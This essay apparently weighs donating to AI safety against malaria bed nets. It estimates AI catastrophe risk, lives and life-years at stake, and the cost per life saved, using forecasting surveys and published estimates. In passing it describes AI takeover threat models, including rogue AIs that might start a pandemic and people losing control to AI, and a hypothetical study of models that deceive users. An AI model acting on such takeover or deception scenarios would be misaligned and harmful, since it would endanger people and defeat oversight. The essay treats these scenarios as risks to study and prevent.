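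Multiplying Christiano's 50% by Redwood Research's 50% gives each living person about a 25% chance of dying because of AI within a few years. Christiano seems to believe something similar. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him telling his Toronto audience that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer kills about a quarter of Canadians. If it would also kill a quarter of the people AI doesn't kill, AI would have to kill more than one person in five to be the more likely cause of death.

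The panel's estimates also need adjusting, because they count a disaster that kills 11% of humanity the same as one that kills everyone. The 2022 tournament gives some idea of how severe forecasters expect such disasters to be. Its specialists gave a 12% chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance of extinction, so almost everybody dies in about a quarter of these disasters. Even if the others killed only 10%, the average share killed would be about a third. The panel's 10% by 2100 under rapid progress is therefore equivalent, in expected deaths, to a chance of between 3% and 10% that everyone dies.

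### How much weight the estimates deserve

Shendruk objects that numbers like Hubinger's sound scientific but rest on no data. That is true in the sense that nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. Each figure sums up a person's judgement about how AI will develop and what could go wrong. But the donor must also make such a judgement, because giving the whole $1 million to nets only makes sense if the risk from AI is small or hard to reduce.

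Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. When people arriving for a public event on AI risk at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, their average answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, as well as to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI. Self-selection may also raise estimates among people who work on AI safety, since many of them chose the field because they were already worried.

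The lower estimates have a different weakness, because they may assume too slow a rate of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panellists how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened on 20 April. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, which was more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 to 3.4 hours.

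The evidence for rapid progress has grown since then. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano points to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Unease is also common beyond safety specialists. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

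This matters because the panel's risk estimates are about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In an earlier round, as Aigazine reports, the experts put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23%. Counting all the rest as slow progress gives a risk of about 2% by 2050:

**(0.23 × 5%) + (0.77 × 1%) ≈ 1.9%**

The true average of the panel's views is probably somewhat higher, because some of the remaining 77% covers progress that isn't slow. A donor who has since raised their estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 50% gets 3%, which is still far below Christiano's figures for the next three years. Much of the remaining disagreement must be about what happens once AI surpasses humans. Some panellists expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

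### How today's population ages out of the count

The second and fourth numbers in the donor's formula depend on how old people are. The table follows the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 over time. It starts from the UN's population estimates and assumes that death rates keep falling slowly, as the UN projects, and that AI doesn't dramatically extend lives. Numbers of people are in billions, and all figures are approximate.

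| Age in 2026 | Alive now | Still alive in 5 years | In 15 years | In 30 years | In 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 20–39 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 40–59 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | Under 0.1 |
| 60 and over | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8.3** | **8.0** | **7.3** | **6.1** | **2.9** |
| Average years left | 48 | 45 | 39 | 30 | 15 |
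| Life-years at stake (billions) | 400 | 360 | 285 | 183 | 44 |

The average of 48 years left is higher than the 40 that Bostrom uses, partly because the table allows for falling death rates.

A later catastrophe would kill fewer of the people alive today, and the life-years lost would fall much faster than the number of deaths. If everyone dies in 30 years instead of 5, the catastrophe kills about a quarter fewer of today's people, but they lose only half as many life-years in total. In 60 years, everyone still alive from today's population will be over 60, and they would lose about an eighth as many life-years as in a catastrophe 5 years from now.

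Suppose two forecasters both put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%. One expects any catastrophe about five years from now, while the other spreads the risk evenly over the next 75 years. The first forecast implies 800 million expected deaths among people alive today and 36 billion lost life-years. The second implies about 520 million deaths and 16 billion life-years. The difference would be much smaller for a donor who counted everyone alive when the catastrophe happened.

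The panel's estimates for rapid progress show the same effect. They put the risk at 10% by 2100, with half of it falling after 2050. If the catastrophe kills the same share of people whenever it comes, the later half of the risk accounts for about a third of expected deaths among people alive today and a quarter of the life-years they lose. Risk after 2050 therefore matters less to the strict donor than to a longtermist.

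The donor's view of AI safety depends heavily on when powerful AI will arrive. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts for transformative AI that range from 2027 to 2047, including a median of 2032 on the prediction website Metaculus in April 2026. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. If it arrives this century, the median date is 2050, and there is a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039.

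If the danger comes when such AI arrives, about 350 billion life-years are at stake in 2032 and about 220 billion in 2050. The same percentage risk therefore matters about 1.6 times as much to the strict donor if AI arrives in 2032. Early arrival may also increase the risk, because people would have less time to prepare. Christiano gives about a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers don't slow down.

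When considering later risks, a donor who counts only people alive in 2026 gives no weight to protecting the roughly 2.5 billion people who will be alive in 2046 but are not yet born. This is odd, because the donor knows that someone with the same view in 2046 will care about them.

### Survivors who lose power or freedom

Counting only deaths assigns no loss to anyone who lives through an AI takeover. Christiano, however, calls a takeover the end of human self-determination even if people survive. One way to include this loss is to count a year of life under AI rule as only part of an ordinary year.

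Suppose AI takes over in five years, when 8 billion of the people alive today are still living, and kills half of them. The 4 billion dead lose 180 billion life-years, and the 4 billion survivors have another 180 billion ahead of them. If losing their freedom makes each of those years a fifth less valuable, the survivors lose the equivalent of 36 billion life-years, which raises the total loss by 20%. The total doubles if life under AI is no better than death, and could more than double only if it is worse. If AI keeps people healthy and comfortable, a few survivors may prefer life under AI to their lives before.

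The adjustment is larger when fewer people die. If a takeover kills only a tenth of humanity, almost all the harm to living people depends on how bad life is for the survivors, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. Redwood Research avoids part of the problem by counting some survivors as dead, such as people whose minds AI has altered without their consent so that they approve of it.

People could also use AI to take away others' freedom. The median expert on the panel sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Those eight include India and the United States, so this could affect more than a billion people alive today even if no one died.

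A donor who wants to count these losses also has to count the benefits of nets that the cost per life saved leaves out, such as protected children's higher earnings in adulthood. Unless survivors of a takeover would be utterly miserable, counting only deaths leaves out a significant but not overwhelming part of the value of both AI safety and the health programme.

### Disasters that kill millions

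AI could also kill large numbers of people without threatening humanity as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about events in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to cause it.

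*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about larger disasters in late 2025. The experts thought that if people carried on as usual, 18 of 24 types of AI risk would each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical precautions, they thought the number would fall to five. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. The remaining five risks include inequality and unemployment, which could easily cost that much without killing a million people.

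A 10% chance of a disaster that kills a million people comes to 100,000 expected deaths. A 1% chance that everyone dies in five years comes to 80 million, more than a disaster certain to kill 50 million. Smaller disasters therefore add little to the expected total for anyone who takes seriously the risk that AI kills everyone.

Smaller disasters matter much more to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. If AI progress is slow, the panel put the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08%. That comes to between 0.7 million and 7 million expected deaths, depending on how many people the disaster kills. A 10% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 20 million people would add 2 million expected deaths.

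Attempts at takeover could kill millions even if they fail. Redwood Research notes that many rogue AIs acting separately would make such deaths more likely, since one of them might benefit from starting a pandemic. Work that prevented these attempts would save people alive today even if AI eventually took over. But a disaster that killed thousands might frighten governments into acting before a worse one happened.

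### Expected deaths and life-years

The last table combines these numbers for three levels of risk and three dates. Each percentage is the chance that AI kills everyone alive at that date. A takeover that kills half of humanity counts at half its probability, so Christiano's 50% appears as 25%. The 10% is the lower bound of Hubinger's estimate, and 0.4% is close to the superforecasters' 2022 figure for extinction.

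| Chance that AI kills everyone | In 5 years | In 30 years | In 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 32 million deaths, 1.4 billion life-years | 24 million deaths, 0.7 billion life-years | 12 million deaths, 0.2 billion life-years |
| 10% | 800 million deaths, 36 billion life-years | 610 million deaths, 18 billion life-years | 290 million deaths, 4.4 billion life-years |
| 25% | 2 billion deaths, 90 billion life-years | 1.5 billion deaths, 46 billion life-years | 730 million deaths, 11 billion life-years |

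People who think the risk is high tend to expect it soon, while the superforecasters spread the risk over the rest of the century. So comparing a 25% risk in 5 years with a 0.4% risk in 30 years reflects their disagreement more fairly than comparing two figures in the same column. The alarmed donor expects about 80 times as many deaths as the sceptical donor, and over 120 times as many lost life-years. Even so, the sceptic's 24 million expected deaths equal about 40 years of malaria deaths at the 2024 rate.

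## How much risk an extra dollar removes

The deaths that AI might cause should affect how the donor spends the $1 million only if money can prevent some of them. The number it can prevent is the least certain figure in the comparison. Nearly all the available estimates began as guesses, and one of those that look most useful is an estimate of what funders should be willing to pay, not of what their money achieves.

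### Where the figures come from

*The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, roughly estimates that $100 billion could plausibly reduce the risk of extinction over the next century by more than one percentage point. For a present generation of 10 billion people, a one-point reduction would save an expected 100 million lives, at $1,000 each. 80,000 Hours expected the next $1 billion to save lives for less, perhaps under $100 each, if it went to neglected problems such as AI safety, on which the world then spent about $10 million a year. The article does not show how it arrived at the one percentage point.

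Lewis was far less optimistic, assuming that a $100 billion project would lower a 1% risk to 0.99%, which works out at $10 trillion per percentage point. He borrowed this assumption from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who were writing about biological threats. In the comments on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a reader described an earlier model that used £5 billion per percentage point, less than a thousandth of Lewis's figure. It assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower the risk by one point. The reader said this assumption was "just pulled from the air" and thought the resulting cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher.

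*How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* (2021), by the researcher Linch Zhang, asks what effective altruists should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million, would pay up to about $300 million for urgent grants, leaned against paying $1 billion for now, and opposed paying much more than $10 billion. With 8 billion lives at stake, these amounts work out to $125, $375, $1,250 and $12,500 per life.

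These figures are bids, and nobody has checked what the money would buy. Zhang reached the lowest one by taking a project that people had recently become willing to fund and calculating the price this implied. A friend of Zhang's got slightly lower numbers by dividing all the money available to effective altruists by the remaining risk, then adjusting for diminishing returns. With $50 billion and Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes, the division alone gives $30 million per 0.01 percentage points. This method would double the price if the movement had twice as much money, even if each dollar achieved the same. According to *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, other people's answers to Zhang's question clustered around $1 billion. In 2022 Zhang warned against basing large decisions on the original range, and saw more reasons to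 raise it than to lower it.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives a much higher price of $200 trillion per world saved, or $25,000 for each of the 8 billion people alive. The grantmaker wanted to know how much good its last dollar would do, because in principle it should fund anything that does more good per dollar than that now and save the rest of its money. Cotra looked for a project that could put billions of dollars to good use, and chose research to speed up vaccines and treatments for new diseases. If the money brings better defences forward by a year, it removes part of one year's pandemic risk.

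Cotra meant the pandemic project as a cautious example of what a very large budget could still buy, and she thought AI work was more cost-effective, so it would be a mistake to use that figure as the price of AI safety. In her later research on the last dollar, she looked at AI and imagined ten projects that would each take a tenth of the money.

### Counting in doublings

A price per percentage point of risk removed is hard to apply to other situations, because it depends on how much people have already spent and how large the risk is. An alternative is to estimate the share of the risk removed each time total effort doubles. 80,000 Hours now defines a problem's solvability in a similar way. Doubling resources might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow.

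For AI safety, the usual guess is that each doubling removes 5–10% of the risk. This range comes from a commenter in an online discussion about careers, who said that somebody else's results would not change much if a doubling had about that effect. A later calculator used 5% as its default, and its creator said nobody had measured it.

A rate of 5–10% per doubling of spending is about what someone would choose if they knew almost nothing about how hard the problem is but were sure that enough money would solve it. Suppose making AI safe could take anywhere from $100 million to $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and success is equally likely to come at any doubling in between. That span contains about 20 doublings, so each has a 5% chance. If the top is only $100 billion, there are about ten, and each has a 10% chance. If half the danger came from governments and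 companies that would ignore a working solution, the rate would be half as high.

Let *S* be all the money anyone has spent on AI safety, *r* the share of the risk that a doubling removes, *p* the risk, and *N* the number of living people who would die. For small values of *r*, the price of saving one more life is then:

**cost per life saved ≈ (*S* × ln 2) ÷ (*r* × *p* × *N*)**

The natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, appears because the earlier dollars in a doubling reduce risk more than the later ones. Suppose total spending is $1 billion, the risk is 5%, doubling spending removes 5% of that risk, and 8 billion lives are at stake. Another $1 billion then lowers the risk from 5% to 4.75% and saves 20 million lives on average, at $50 each. The cost per life rises from about $35 for the first of those dollars, when total spending is $1 billion, to a little over $70 for the last, when the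 total is nearly $2 billion.

If total spending is already $10 billion, saving a life costs about $350. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% risk instead of 5%, the cost is $460 when total spending is $1 billion and $4,600 when it is $10 billion. Both of these figures assume that all of the superforecasters' risk falls in the next few years. The table instead uses expected deaths among people alive today, which take into account when the catastrophe happens.

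| Risk that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk a doubling removes | $1 billion spent | $10 billion spent | $100 billion spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, in 30 years (24 million expected deaths) | 5% | $580 | $5,800 | $58,000 |
| 0.4%, in 30 years | 1% | $2,900 | $29,000 | $290,000 |
| 5%, in 5 years (400 million expected deaths) | 5% | $35 | $350 | $3,500 |
| 5%, in 5 years | 1% | $170 | $1,700 | $17,000 |
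| 25%, in 5 years (2 billion expected deaths) | 5% | $7 | $70 | $700 |
| 25%, in 5 years | 1% | $35 | $350 | $3,500 |

Saving a life with bed nets costs the strict donor about $9,500, or nearly $19,000 at GiveWell's funding threshold. With $10 billion already spent on AI safety, further spending matches the $9,500 figure if doubling that total removes about 3% of the sceptic's risk. If the risk is instead 5% in five years, the doubling has to remove less than 0.2% of it.

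#### Why the average misleads

In the same model, past spending can look much more cost-effective than the next dollar. If the field had spent about $60 million in total when its budget was $10 million a year, reaching a total of $2 billion took five doublings. If each doubling cut the risk by 5%, together they would have lowered it by 23%, for instance from 6.5% to 5%. That comes to nearly 120 million lives for less than $2 billion, or about $17 each, compared with about $70 for the next life.

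This also gives the donor a way to test a proposed rate. Anyone who accepts 5% per doubling must believe that AI would be noticeably more dangerous today without the past decade's safety work. Some people believe the difference would be even larger. A commenter on Zhang's question assumed the field had about 100 researchers and said they would have been at least twice as worried about AI without those researchers and all their past work. If that work amounted to ten doublings, halving the risk implies a rate of about 7%. That is consistent with the usual range, but it is one person's intuition about the same unknown.

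Returns also may not follow this curve. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one commenter expects logarithmic returns, as in the doubling model, but says they might increase over the first $100 million or 100 people. Another point in that discussion is that AI safety has no settled methods yet, so there may be no easy tasks for early researchers. If a solution needs a large organisation with many kinds of expertise, the first few hundred scattered researchers might achieve little, while the next few thousand might achieve a lot.

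#### From a career to a sum of money

People who work on AI safety sometimes measure their effect in microdooms. One microdoom is a one in a million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, which saves about 8,000 present lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Estimates depend heavily on the model. Suppose that growing the field from one person to 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that each doubling lowers it by the same amount. One more career then lowers the risk by about 50 microdooms in a field of 350 people, but by 16 in a field of 1,100. If instead growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and each added person contributes equally, one career lowers it by about 10 microdooms.

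If a 20-year career costs $5 million and averts 16 microdooms, the cost is about $40 per life. If it averts 10, the cost is a little over $60. Both figures depend on the assumption that people could remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. A donor who thinks the total risk is 5% would have to redo the calculation with a smaller reduction.

Field-wide averages also don't show the large differences between researchers. If a tenth of them produce nine-tenths of the benefit, a dollar spent on that group does nine times as much good as the average dollar, and a dollar spent on the others does about a ninth as much. A donor who can tell good projects from bad ones might gain more from that skill than from a better estimate of *r*.

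### What the field has already spent

Nobody seems to have published a dependable total for AI safety spending, so the best starting point is a headcount. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them in technical research, which was growing by about 21% a year. If each person costs $250,000 a year, annual spending is $275 million. If spending had grown steadily at 21% a year, cumulative spending through 2025 would be about $1.6 billion, and another year would bring it close to $2 billion. The headcount is uncertain because it relies on a guess about how many people at policy organisations work on AI safety, and a reader objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

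The companies' safety teams are small compared with the rest of their workforce. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 350 people at $1 million each, they cost $350 million a year, more than the rest of the field combined.

Computing power for safety research could cost far more than salaries. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that initially gives 5% of its computing power to safety, 50% to making its models more capable and 45% to customers. The 5% is an assumption, but if it held across the industry, $1 billion of every $20 billion spent on computing would go to safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to work on controlling superintelligence over four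 years.

How much of this spending belongs in *S* depends on its purpose. Companies would pay to make a chatbot follow instructions even if nobody feared a catastrophe, and some of that work may do nothing to prevent one. The total is about $2 billion without company spending and could be $10 billion or more with it. With a 5% risk in five years and a 5% rate, the donor's price per life is about $70 if the total is $2 billion and $350 if it is $10 billion.

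The field has changed a lot since 80,000 Hours made its estimate. At the time, 80,000 Hours said it might move to a different problem if resources for reducing these risks grew a hundredfold. For AI safety research, that would mean $1 billion a year, which AI companies and outside organisations together may already spend.

#### The total when the danger arrives

In the doubling model, the risk depends on how much work people have done by the time dangerous AI arrives, so the price per life depends on what the field will have spent by then, not just what it has spent so far. The donor's $1 million adds to that total whether it comes early or late. If the total reaches $30 billion, the price per life is about $1,000 on the same 5% assumptions, not the $70 that today's narrow total implies. A commenter made a similar point to Zhang, that effective altruists already had billions waiting to be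 spent, so anyone deciding whether to earn money for future donations should expect those donations to buy less.

Early money has an advantage only when it pays for something later money cannot, such as training researchers who need years to become useful or starting work that can't be rushed. Cotra expected the most opportunities to appear five to ten years before transformative AI. Before that period, people know less about what the danger will look like, and closer to transformative AI, the field may have so much money that another donation makes little difference. If transformative AI arrives as soon as Conrad expects, the best of that period may already have passed.

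Future spending also widens the gap between alarmed and sceptical donors' estimates of the cost per life saved. For a sceptic who expects any catastrophe to be 30 years away, total spending could reach $100 billion by then, which puts the cost at $58,000 per life. For an alarmed donor who expects a 25% risk in five years and a final total of $10 billion, the cost is $70. The sceptic's figure is more than 800 times higher. Expected deaths account for a factor of about 80, and the difference in total spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 10.

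### What evidence could narrow the rate

The donor would like to know whether doubling the effort removes 1% of the risk or 10%. For malaria nets, researchers could compare children who had nets with children who did not. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* explains that no such trial is possible for existential risk, because nobody can try different policies on several copies of the world. The paper favours estimating intermediate results and checking against a maximum price, with some use of expert intuition.

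Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve. His example of a useful answer was that $10 million to some organisation might lower the risk of extinction by 2035 by 0.01% to 0.1%. If these are percentage points, even the low end is nearly 30 times the reduction the doubling model gives for a 5% risk, a 5% rate and $10 billion of spending.

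The replies explained why such estimates are scarce. Michael Dickens, who has built cost-effectiveness models, said readers would disagree about the inputs and that changing them would radically change the results, but he still thought more people should try. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy pointed out that the field changes quickly, so an estimate may be out of date within a few years. Some studies GiveWell uses took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, does make cost-effectiveness estimates for this work. The AI researcher Neel Nanda thought a public estimate could be useful if it came with explicit assumptions about AI and applied only to people who shared them.

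Laboratory results are the most precise evidence available, but they are a long way from deaths. Suppose a $1 million project halves the rate at which today's small AI models deceive their users, and researchers measure this exactly. To turn the result into lives, a donor might guess as follows (every number is invented):

- **5%** is the chance that the method also works on models powerful enough to be dangerous.
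- **10%** is the share of the total risk that comes from this kind of deception.
- **50%** is the chance that the companies use the method.
- **10%** is the chance that nobody else would have found it in time.

Multiplying these together, and then by one half for the measured improvement, gives a relative reduction of about one in 8,000. If the risk is 5%, the project saves 50,000 lives on average, at $20 each. If all four guesses are three times too high, the cost per life rises to $1,620. If they are five times too high, it rises to $12,500, which is more than the $9,500 for nets. None of this uncertainty comes from the halving, which is the only measured number in the calculation.

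Better experiments could still improve the first guess. The donor would have reason to raise the 5% if methods that worked on small models kept working on each larger generation, and to lower it if they repeatedly failed. Either result would provide little evidence about whether companies will use the method under commercial pressure, or what share of the danger it addresses.

People have been better able to estimate their effect on the risk from asteroids. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million tracking large ones, which, on a generous estimate, might have lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. That would save 8,000 present lives on average, at $12,500 each. The astronomers knew what the dangerous objects looked like, and could count the ones they had found and calculate where each was going. Their work removed most of the expected loss, but the price per life was high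 because the original risk was tiny. AI safety might save many more lives per dollar even if it removes a far smaller share of a larger risk.

#### What a model can add

In Gan's more detailed model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers every later danger, so computing power spent on it early reduces risk over a longer period. That computing power comes from customers, and a regulator limits their loss, in the main case to the equivalent of about two months of service. Within that limit, spending early on safety lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51% in the model, and a 25% chance to 14%.

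These reductions are large, but they depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, and a donor can't use them to check whether those assumptions are right. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control, which might not kill everybody.

The model is more useful for showing what policy work could be worth. A donor with $1 million cannot buy much computing power, but can pay people to argue for a rule that makes companies redirect theirs. Suppose the rule would lower the risk from 25% to 14%, and that losing control would kill half of humanity, as Redwood Research roughly estimates. The rule would then save an expected 440 million lives. To match the 105 or so lives that nets would save at $9,500 each, the donation has to raise the chance of the rule by only about one in four million. The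 donor has no reliable way to tell whether the donation raises that chance by one in four million or one in 400 million, and at one in 400 million it would save about a hundredth as many lives as nets.

### Safety work that raises the risk

The calculations so far assume that safety work never does harm, but one commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* thought it was unclear whether past efforts, apart from bringing people into the field, had done more good than harm.

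Safety research can speed up AI directly. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, which brings in customers and money for the next model. Gan accounts for this by modeling versions of safety research that also advance capabilities. Public warnings about powerful AI can have a similar effect by persuading ambitious people that it is worth building. Some critics think early concern about AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.

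Other harms come from people trusting the research too much. A company that can point to a safety team may find it easier to release a model that it ought to hold back. Fixing small failures could also prevent the minor disasters that would have persuaded governments to act. These effects are hard to weigh because the same project can also do good. For example, a company's safety team may be the group that stops the release of a dangerous product.

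Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, includes the possibility of harm in a public tool for comparing charitable causes. Under the tool's default settings, a small project on AI misalignment has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. These defaults are also judgements, but readers can use them to see how much the possibility of harm matters.

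If a bad result does as much damage as a good result does good, the expected benefit is proportional to 70% − 30% = 40%, compared with 70% if bad results did no harm. Saving a life then costs 75% more. If a bad result does twice as much damage as a good one does good, the benefit is proportional to 70% − 60% = 10%, and saving a life costs seven times as much as it would if bad results did no harm. Slightly worse odds would make the project harmful on average.

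People often try to be cautious by assuming that a project has only a small chance of working. A 3.6% chance of having any effect makes a project about 28 times as expensive per life as certain success would, but its expected benefit is still positive. This adjustment leaves out the possibility that the project does more harm than good, which could make the expected benefit negative. A donor can reduce that uncertainty by asking an organisation how its past work might have sped up AI and what it now does differently.

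### Work that delays AI

Some donor-funded policy work aims to slow AI down. On Bostrom's premises, delay means more people alive today die, unless it also makes AI safer. He compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Whether to wait depends on how much safer the operation becomes in the meantime.

His premises imply a simple test. The 62 million or so people who die each year are 0.75% of those now alive. By waiting a year, they lose their chance of a very long life, which was 1 − *x*, where *x* is the risk that AI kills everyone. A year's delay is worth its cost only if it lowers that risk by more than:

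**0.75% × (1 − *x*)**

The delay has to bring a 10% risk down to about 9.3%, or a 25% risk to about 24.4%.

The doubling model gives some idea of whether a year's delay is likely to pass Bostrom's test. If spending grows by 21% a year, it goes through a little over a quarter of a doubling in that time. If each doubling removes 5% of the risk, a year of extra work removes only about 1.4% of it. That lowers a 10% risk to 9.86%, which falls well short of the test. If the risk is 25% and each doubling removes 10% of it, the year lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, and the delay just passes.

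Delay would be worth much more at some stages of AI development than at others. Researchers who could examine a nearly finished superintelligence might learn more in a few months than in a decade of work on weaker systems. Bostrom concludes that in many cases it would be best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A donor who agrees with him should prefer groups working to make such a pause possible over those trying to slow all AI research now. On his premises, even safety research that speeds up AI does some good, because it brings the medical benefits forward.

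Gan's model includes a downside of delay unrelated to medicine. Training each more capable system carries some risk, which slower progress doesn't change. The rest of the risk accumulates while a powerful system is in use, so staying longer at a dangerous level of capability adds to it. Slowing down helps only if safety knowledge grows fast enough to offset the risk from those extra months.

Bostrom compares ordinary life with death and with a very long good life. He deliberately sets aside unusual outcomes, including futures worse than death, and one critic objected to this omission. The critic argued that if AI obeys a few powerful people, they might keep everyone else in servitude for as long as medicine can keep them alive. Others answered that machines would remove any economic reason for forced labour, and that merely selfish rulers could afford to treat people well. The critic thought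 that the wish to dominate others would survive without an economic reason. If a year of servitude is as bad as an ordinary year is good, turning a chance of centuries in servitude into a chance of centuries of good life counts twice as much as preventing the same chance of death. A delay that did this would need to shift only about half as much probability to pass the test.

A donor can also doubt that AI will extend lives. If it won't, delaying AI gives living people more time before a possible catastrophe, and they lose little by waiting. Postponing a 10% risk of everyone's death by one week gives 8 billion people about 15 million extra life-years on average, as many as $1.4 billion spent on bed nets would buy at $90 per life-year. But if every extra year counts equally, a delay that doesn't make AI safer loses more expected life-years than it gains once the donor gives AI more than about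 a 1% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives.

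## Published estimates of cost per life, and what drives their differences

Several people have estimated what AI safety costs per life saved by guessing the chance of a catastrophe and the share of that chance a given sum would remove. Their estimates range from under $100 to more than $100,000, compared with GiveWell's average of $5,500 for malaria nets. Most of the spread comes from differences in those two guesses.

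### Lewis and Lifland

Lewis's estimate covers extinction from every cause, not just AI. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* starts from 7.6 billion people with 32.5 years left each, or 247 billion life-years. The assumed 1% risk of extinction this century is the same every year, so it comes to 0.01% a year. Spending $1 billion in one year removes a hundredth of that year's risk, which falls from 0.01% to 0.0099%:

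**7.6 billion × 0.000001 = 7,600 lives, or 247,000 life-years**

The estimated cost of AI safety work is about $132,000 per life saved, or $4,000 per life-year. Bed nets cost about $90 per life-year, so on these inputs health aid saves about 45 times as many life-years per dollar.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a rough estimate for AI alone in 2022 and got a very different answer. Lifland took an old guess by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would lower AI risk by 1%, assumed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years, and read the 1% as a relative reduction. With Ord's 10% risk and 8 billion people, the sum is:

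**$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375 per life**

Lifland's figure for GiveWell's charities was $4,500 per life. He still described AI safety and global health as about equally cost-effective, because he thought estimates this rough could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

Lewis's price is 351 times Lifland's, and three inputs account for the whole gap.

| Input | Lewis | Lifland | Effect on the price |
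|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 10% | 10 times |
| Cost of removing 1% of that risk | $100 billion | $3 billion | 33 times |
| People alive | 7.6 billion | 8 billion | 1.05 times |
| **Price per life** | **$132,000** | **$375** | **351 times** |

Neither of them had evidence for the cost of removing 1% of the risk, which makes the largest difference to the cost per life. Lifland's figure for pandemics shows how much this assumption can vary. He started with the same paper on biological threats that Lewis had used, which assumes that $250 billion removes 1% of the risk. With Ord's 3% risk from pandemics, that gives about $104,000 per life, close to Lewis's estimate. But the paper calls its assumption conservative, so Lifland divided the result by about 100 and used $1,000.

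A commenter on Lewis's post had already made an estimate much like Lifland's. The commenter assumed a 10% risk over 50 years and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk, which gave $125 per life, but added that they were probably not quite that optimistic.

The strict donor has to adjust Lifland's figure too. Ord's 10% covers a century, and if the risk is the same every year, only about 4 billion of today's people will on average be alive when the catastrophe comes. That doubles the cost per life from $375 to about $750. One reader also objected that tens of billions of dollars will probably go to reducing these risks, and that later money may achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion. If $375 applies to the first billion, the later cost per life is $3,750 to $37,500 before the adjustment for age, and saving a life with nets costs less than most of that range.

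#### Two ways to average a price

Lewis's own headline figure is a mean of $9,200 per life-year, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Yet he expects $1 billion to save about 330,000 life-years, which works out at only $3,000 each. (The 330,000 is higher than the 247,000 above because Lewis entered his inputs as ranges, and the average fall in risk came out at 1.3 in a million instead of one in a million.)

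Estimates of cost per life-year can differ because some divide spending by the average number of life-years saved, while others average the cost per life-year across possible outcomes. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 60,000 or 600,000 life-years. The first method divides $1 billion by the average, 330,000 life-years, and gives about $3,000 per life-year. The second averages the costs in the two cases, about $16,700 and $1,700, and gives about $9,200.

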